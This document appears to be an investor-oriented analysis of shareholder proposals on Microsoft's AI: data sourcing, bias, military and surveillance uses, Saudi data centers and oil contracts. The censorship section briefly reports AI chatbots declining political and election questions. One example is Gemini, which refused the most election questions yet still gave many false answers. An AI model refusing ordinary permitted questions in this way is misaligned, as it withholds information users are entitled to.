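| Title | AI Data Sourcing Accountability | AI Data Usage Oversight |
| Request | Yearly report on risks, remedies and effectiveness | Same wording |
| Recall | Users object to the planned feature | Microsoft has released it after a delay |
| New complaints | — | Little disclosure on retained user data; no public measures of success |
| EU training-data summary | Due to begin in 2025 | Required since August 2025 |
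| California reporting | Not mentioned | Required from January 2026 |
| Support | 36.19% | 13.36% |

The proposal's text does not explain the fall in support. The request is word for word the same in PRI's copies of *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* and *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*, the later supporting argument is if anything a little stronger, and the filer was the same. The new title may have confused some people, since GeekWire described the 2025 proposal as about customer data, although the request concerned external data. That confusion seems too minor to explain the loss of more than a billion votes.

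The identical wording also makes it much more likely that the 2025 vote counts as the second on the same subject, which would let Microsoft refuse the next such proposal.

Support for repeated proposals generally fell somewhat between the two meetings, by about 4.5 points for the one on data centers and about one point for the one on oil and gas. Support for the AI data proposal fell by almost 23 points, so the general decline accounts for at most a fifth of that drop.

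Proxy advisers could explain more. Glass Lewis backed the data proposal in 2024 because it thought more disclosure would help shareholders understand how Microsoft manages AI risks. But it also backed the misinformation proposal, which got about half as much support at the same meeting, so its advice alone cannot explain the 36%. Investors must have seen something different in the data proposal. Several European investors, including VidaCaixa and EdenTree, had announced that they would vote for it, so its appeal went well beyond American conservatives. No single shareholder held enough shares to cause the fall in support, but Vanguard and BlackRock together did, as did the many smaller investors who follow an adviser. The fall would therefore be consistent with a change in an adviser's recommendation or in the policies of a few large institutions.

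The new laws are also consistent with the fall in support. In 2024 the board had described the training-data summary required by Article 53 of the EU's AI Act as an upcoming duty. By the 2025 vote the duty was in force, the EU had issued a template, and California's rules were a month away. The investors Microsoft approached about these laws held over 35% of its shares, more than enough to account for the lost votes if it persuaded half of them. However, Microsoft approached them during the fiscal year that began in July 2024, so some of those contacts may have come before the 2024 vote, when support was higher.

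The legal explanation probably accounts for part of the voting result, because it is the main thing the board added to its case. The vote totals cannot show whether it mattered more than a change at the proxy advisers or large funds.

Shareholders who accepted the legal argument were relying partly on disclosures that Microsoft had promised but not yet made. In October 2025, two months after the European duty began, Microsoft still described its report as "upcoming" and wrote that it would complete the template for "specific models". It was also working with regulators to keep its trade secrets out of the required disclosures. The law also covers OpenAI, which gives some support to the board's claim that OpenAI should answer for its own data. But a summary of training content is narrower than what the group requested. Investors can learn from it what kinds of material went into a model, but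 not what a lost copyright case would cost Microsoft.

### Censorship

In 2025 the American Conservative Values ETF, an investment fund, asked how Microsoft oversees the risk that its generative AI is biased against religious or political views. The fund argued that chatbots are becoming a main source of information, so the rules on their output will matter more than the rules on social media did. Microsoft's rules prohibit hate speech, including content that insults or excludes people because of their gender identity or sexual orientation. The fund considered such terms so vague that they could block legitimate opinions on religion, sexuality and public health. It also pointed to laws in the EU and elsewhere that press companies to suppress some speech.

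This is a reasonable concern. A user who gets no answer, or a slanted one, may not know which rule caused it, and a few companies make those rules for very large numbers of people. The fund's evidence was weaker, however. It cited reports that Copilot had refused political questions and that Microsoft's AI had screened Bible content, along with Google's AI-generated images of Black founding fathers. A few incidents, one of them at another company, do not establish a consistent bias. It is also unclear how Microsoft could violate users' constitutional right to free speech, as the fund suggested, since that right restrains the government.

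The board replied that freedom of expression is one of Microsoft's principles and that the company tests its products for effects on expression, including how they respond to prompts, but the board gave no results on political or religious bias. It cited the Global Network Initiative's outside assessments and the Responsible AI Transparency Report. It recommended the transparency report for its details on safeguards against misinformation, although the fund had complained that such safeguards block legitimate views.

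The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, filed a related proposal on Microsoft's European Security Program. The program, which Microsoft announced in June 2025, gives European governments free help against cyberattacks. The think tank feared that governments would use the program to police speech. It noted that Microsoft was working with Europol's cybercrime center and the CyberPeace Institute, a nonprofit, and that these bodies had written about combating "online hate speech" and "harmful content". It also argued that a scandal could cost Microsoft billions.

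Microsoft said this mischaracterized the program, which shares information about ransomware and about hackers in Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. It added that its work with the CyberPeace Institute helps protect nonprofits from attack and is not strictly part of the program. The board has the stronger argument, because the think tank inferred censorship mostly from the broader missions of Microsoft's partners. But Microsoft also wrote that the program helps governments fight foreign influence operations. Identifying those operations requires judging what people publish, so the concern has some basis.

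The proposal on AI bias received 0.69% support and the one on the security program 0.79%. On AI bias, Microsoft counted 35.5 million votes for and 43.8 million abstentions. Having a conservative filer does not by itself explain such low support, since the training-data proposal on the same ballot also had one and got about 19 times as many votes.

### Where the filers disagree, and what both could use

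The shareholders who filed proposals on misinformation want Microsoft to stop its AI from spreading falsehoods. The American Conservative Values ETF thinks that rules against misinformation already suppress legitimate views. A stricter filter would probably ease the first concern and worsen the second, especially on subjects such as public health, where people disagree about what is false.

The conflict is clear in election questions. In 2024 Google made Gemini decline many of them to avoid giving wrong answers. Someone worried about misinformation could see this as sensible, while someone worried about censorship could see it as keeping political information from voters. Declining more questions also does not guarantee accuracy. In the Democracy Reporting International study, Gemini refused the most questions and also gave the most false or misleading answers.

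That study counted both errors and refusals. Microsoft could likewise publish how often Copilot gives a false answer, how often it declines to answer, and whether either rate differs between left-wing and right-wing questions or between questions about different religions. The two groups would still disagree about where to set the filter, but they would be using the same figures.

They might not agree on who should do the counting. Open MIC praised NewsGuard's test of Designer, but in 2024 a Republican-led House committee began investigating NewsGuard over its potential role in "censorship campaigns", an accusation NewsGuard rejected. Microsoft could reduce this problem by publishing the test questions and answers with the scores, so that readers who distrust the tester can judge for themselves.

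## Proposals on military, government and oil-industry uses of Microsoft's AI

Other shareholders were more concerned about who buys Microsoft's technology and how they use it. They asked for reports on its work for armies, police forces, governments with poor human rights records and oil producers. Microsoft can refuse a contract, but it sees much less of how customers use its technology after the sale, so a large part of the argument is about how closely it should monitor them.

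### Weapons

Harrington Investments filed both the 2022 proposal on military products and the 2024 proposal on weapons development. In 2024 the firm asked for an independent report on the reputational and financial risks of "being identified as a company involved in the development of weapons", which is a narrower question than whether the products do harm.

The product at issue was an augmented reality headset that Microsoft adapted for the US Army to give soldiers night vision, thermal sensing and readings of their vital signs. In Microsoft's 2024 proxy statement, Harrington wrote that the contract had grown from $479 million to $22 billion, and quoted a 2019 letter in which employees said they "did not sign up to develop weapons". Harrington also noted that the headset had given soldiers headaches and motion sickness in tests, and that Chinese state media had shown troops wearing a commercial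 version.

The letter and the failed tests are relevant to Microsoft's reputation. Another of Harrington's examples, a lawsuit accusing Microsoft and other companies of marketing guns to young people, had nothing to do with military contracts. Harrington gave no estimate of lost sales or departing staff. The contract itself was not a large financial risk, since even the full $22 billion equals only about 9% of Microsoft's fiscal 2024 revenue and the army would presumably pay it over several years.

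The board replied that Microsoft had worked with the US military for over four decades and that the company's senior leaders had decided not to withhold technology from "institutions that citizens have elected in democracies". It said that members of the responsible AI team and outside ethics experts had helped review the headset, and that employees who objected to a project could raise their concerns. The reply reasonably answered the ethical question, since voters have more right than a supplier to decide how their army is equipped, but it said little about reputation and cost, which Harrington had asked about.

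Glass Lewis recommended voting for the proposal, but it received only 15.26%.

### Police, immigration agencies and facial recognition

Boston Common's 2022 proposal on government use received almost twice as much support as Harrington's at the same meeting. Microsoft had already responded to an earlier resolution on government customers by commissioning the law firm Foley Hoag, according to *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a 2025 briefing in support of the human rights due diligence proposal. The firm assessed the cloud and AI services that Microsoft licenses to US police, prisons and immigration agencies.

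Foley Hoag reported in 2023 that it had found no direct evidence that these products caused or contributed to human rights harms. It also found that Microsoft's teams usually had no formal procedure for spotting human rights risks. It made 23 recommendations, including that Microsoft consider assessing its relationships with military agencies. The filers say Microsoft has never publicly confirmed that it did so. In 2025, the board described the company's human rights program as "robust".

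Microsoft restricts government access to some of its facial recognition tools. It had earlier faced criticism over AnyVision, an Israeli surveillance company in which it invested in 2019. After press reports that AnyVision's technology was being used to watch Palestinians in the West Bank, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The firm found no mass surveillance, but Microsoft sold its stake. The filers argue that Microsoft pays less attention to ordinary cloud storage because the danger is less obvious.

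### The Israeli military's use of Azure

The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, led the filing of the human rights due diligence proposal in July 2025. The filers asked how well Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. They relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Microsoft says it follows. Under these principles, companies working in conflict areas should take extra care.

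Early in 2025, the Guardian and the Associated Press reported that Israel's military relied on Microsoft's technology in the war in Gaza. Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm. In May it said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or devices. The filers considered this a significant gap, and also complained that Microsoft had not named the outside firm or defined harm.

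On August 6, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored about 200 million hours of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure, including in data centers in the Netherlands and Ireland. The outlets based their reporting on internal Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. They also reported that the military used the recordings to help decide what to attack.

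Covington & Burling conducted a second review for Microsoft, with technical help from a consulting firm. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records and did not open the Israeli military's files. On September 25, Microsoft announced that the reviewers had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the Israeli Ministry of Defense's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

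### Did the process work?

Both sides cited these events before the December vote. The board said they demonstrated Microsoft's commitment "through concrete action and transparency". Microsoft had investigated a specific allegation and cut off services to a government customer within 50 days, and had promised to publish the factual findings.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final account of the matter, contains another point in the board's favor. After the attacks of October 7, 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and denying others. Its staff could evidently refuse a military customer's requests without press criticism prompting them to.

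The filers have the better argument about detection. The data was in Microsoft's own cloud, so the fact that the company cannot see customers' servers does not explain why the first review missed it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the Guardian had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. But the second review based its findings on Microsoft's own documents, emails and messages, many of which presumably existed in May.

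The first reviewers did not have the Guardian's details about the unit, the type of data and the countries where it was stored, which would have made the records much easier to search. Reading customers' files would also be a poor solution for Microsoft, since hospitals and law firms use the same cloud and need the same privacy. But the second review found problems without reading them.

The choice of reviewer is also a concern. Microsoft revealed in its 2025 proxy statement that Covington had also done the external part of the first review. Microsoft then asked the firm to recommend improvements to its due diligence, which was awkward because Covington might have to explain what its own earlier work had missed. Smith, who oversees Microsoft's human rights commitments, is a former Covington partner. Covington reported evidence against a customer in the second review, so it was not simply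 protecting its client, but a shareholder could still reasonably want another firm to judge whether the process works.

Overall, these events support the filers. Microsoft acted quickly after reporters described the problem, but its own process had neither prevented nor detected the misuse. Disabling the services may not have ended the surveillance, since Microsoft noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. According to *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, the second review appears not to have examined whether the recordings contributed to attacks on civilians.

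### What Microsoft changed in 2026

Microsoft published its final account in *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* in June 2026, around the time of Nagraj (2026). Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft still supplied the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation.

Microsoft and the filers have both described the findings loosely. In October 2025, Microsoft told shareholders that some of the ministry's use had violated its terms of service, but in its final account it wrote only that evidence supported parts of the Guardian's reporting. The filers overstated the findings in their proposal for 2026, published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group. They wrote that Microsoft had "confirmed" that its cloud stored mass surveillance data. Microsoft could not have confirmed this because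 it never looked at the content.

The company announced five follow-up steps:

- more effective human rights checks before it signs national security contracts
- a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US
- periodic reviews of its policies and how it applies them when a project or the political situation changes
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use and on when to raise a question
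- a way for employees to report concerns about technology, anonymously if they wish

Microsoft introduced the reporting channel, called Trusted Technology Review, in the fall of 2025. It told shareholders about the channel in a November 5 supplement to its proxy statement, according to Boardroom Alpha. Shareholders voted on the due diligence proposal a month later.

Some of these steps address plausible causes of the failure. Reporters had alleged that some Microsoft engineers knew the stored data included raw intelligence, and that employees in Israel seemed to understand its military purpose. Managers might have learned of this earlier if employees had had a safe way to report it, and if those with security clearances had had clear rules on what they could tell the company.

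Microsoft gave no deadlines for most of the work and no way to measure whether it succeeds. It had also promised to publish Covington's recommendations, but it described areas of work that combine Covington's suggestions with its own ideas, so readers cannot tell what Covington advised or whether Microsoft rejected any of the advice.

Stricter checks on national security contracts could also miss smaller customers. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that Landasoft, a Chinese company implicated in the surveillance of Uyghurs, had signed up for Azure through a self-service portal in 2018. Microsoft said it had retired the portal in 2021 and deleted any data related to the company.

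The 2026 proposal adds allegations about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The filers cite press reports that ICE uses Microsoft's cloud in its immigration crackdown, and say that employees have filed internal ethics reports about this. Microsoft says it does not believe ICE uses the cloud for mass surveillance. The filers also cite Microsoft's partnership with Palantir, a data analysis company whose software runs on Azure and is used in immigration enforcement.

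In August 2026, a year after workers, former employees and activists set up camp at Microsoft's headquarters, the organizers were still demanding that the company cut ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

### Data centers in Saudi Arabia

Olga Bell Greenbaum D'Angelo, an individual shareholder, filed the 2024 and 2025 proposals on data centers in countries with serious human rights problems. Her main example was Saudi Arabia, where Microsoft completed a data center in December 2024, according to the 2025 proposal. She cited a US State Department report on pervasive surveillance and arrests for online activity there. Saudi agents had also recruited spies inside Twitter to obtain information about dissidents.

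Microsoft has signed the Trusted Cloud Principles, under which cloud companies promise to support laws that let governments request data through a transparent process consistent with human rights standards. D'Angelo objected that no recognized body enforces the principles and that Saudi law gives state agencies broad access to data.

The board replied that Microsoft had worked with an independent expert to assess the Saudi project before deciding it could operate there responsibly. The assessors consulted human rights experts, identified risks and suggested ways to reduce them. D'Angelo was wrong to repeat in 2025 that Microsoft had provided no evidence of an assessment, because the board had already described this one in 2024. Her complaint about secrecy is better founded, since the board did not list the risks or say which of the suggested measures Microsoft had adopted in Saudi Arabia.

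The board described the company's safeguards only in general terms, saying that in some countries Microsoft does not offer consumer services or facial recognition, or stores data elsewhere. Its example of a limit on customers also became vaguer, changing from "not serving law enforcement agencies" in 2024 to "limiting access to higher risk customers" in 2025. Microsoft may have changed only the wording, but shareholders cannot tell whether it has begun selling to police forces it previously refused.

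The hardest case is a government demand that is legal locally but violates human rights. Microsoft says that it considers both local law and international norms, and that it must obey local law, but it does not say what it would do when the two conflict. Twice a year it publishes how many demands for customer data it received from each country's government, and how often it rejected them or handed over data. These figures would help outsiders see how Microsoft handles official requests from Saudi Arabia, but they would not reveal an employee who was spying.

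The proposal received 32.03% support in 2024 and 27.48% in 2025. Microsoft's fuller reply may have persuaded some investors. Others may have preferred the new due diligence proposal, which covered more of Microsoft's business, although they could have voted for both.

### Oil and gas

In 2025, As You Sow asked Microsoft for a report on the climate and financial risks of selling AI and other advanced technology for oil and gas production. It cited a 2022 study that found Microsoft held nearly 60% of the industry's cloud contracts. It also claimed that two of these contracts had a greater effect on emissions than Microsoft's entire reported footprint, which includes its operations, the energy it buys and its supply chain.

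This claim concerns "enabled" emissions, which occur because the technology helps a customer produce more fuel. They are difficult to estimate because an analyst has to judge how much of the oil would have stayed in the ground without Microsoft, and whether a competitor would have sold the producer similar tools. As You Sow cited a campaign website for the figure and did not explain the method, so the comparison deserves some caution.

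The board argued that accounting standards do not require such disclosure. That is a fair reason not to add these estimates to an official carbon total, but it does not rule out the separate report on the risks that As You Sow had requested. The board also defended sales to energy companies partly by saying that Microsoft's technology reduces emissions. It conceded that the technology "may lead to enhanced recovery", meaning more oil from the same field, but gave no figures for either effect. As You Sow's charge of greenwashing is strongest here, because Microsoft advertises the climate benefits of its AI while leaving out the extra oil.

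Under principles it published in 2022, Microsoft sells standard products to any energy company, but helps develop specialized tools for finding and extracting fossil fuels only with companies that have publicly committed to net zero emissions. This may not be much of a restriction, because such a commitment can exclude emissions from burning the fuel that a producer sells. In 2024, As You Sow contrasted Microsoft with Google, which had announced in 2020 that it would stop building custom AI tools for oil and gas extraction.

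### Why the human rights proposals got more support

In 2025, the due diligence proposal received 26.34% of the vote and the oil and gas proposal 8.75%. According to GeekWire, ISS recommended voting for the due diligence proposal, which is rare for a first-time filing, and Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, campaigned against the proposal, saying it was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel. The filers asked for a report and did not ask Microsoft to end any contracts, but some supporters saw the vote as a judgment on the company's work for the Israeli military.

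If the largest investors, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, together still had close to 30% of the votes, they cannot all have voted all their shares for the due diligence proposal. Vanguard and BlackRock each had more than 10% of the votes, so neither can have voted all its shares for the oil and gas proposal.

The Guardian's reporting probably increased support for the due diligence proposal, but it cannot explain the whole gap in support. In 2024, before those reports, the data center proposal received 32.03% support and the oil and gas proposal 9.71%. Glass Lewis opposed both that year, so its advice does not explain the difference either.

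A likelier reason is that the human rights filers asked how Microsoft enforces commitments it has already made, which an investor can support without objecting to any particular customer. An oil company that uses AI to find more oil is using the product as intended and breaks no Microsoft rule. Many large funds also own shares in oil companies and may not want to discourage the business. The weapons proposal fits this explanation. It also concerned a product used as intended, and in 2024 it received less than half the support of the data center proposal.
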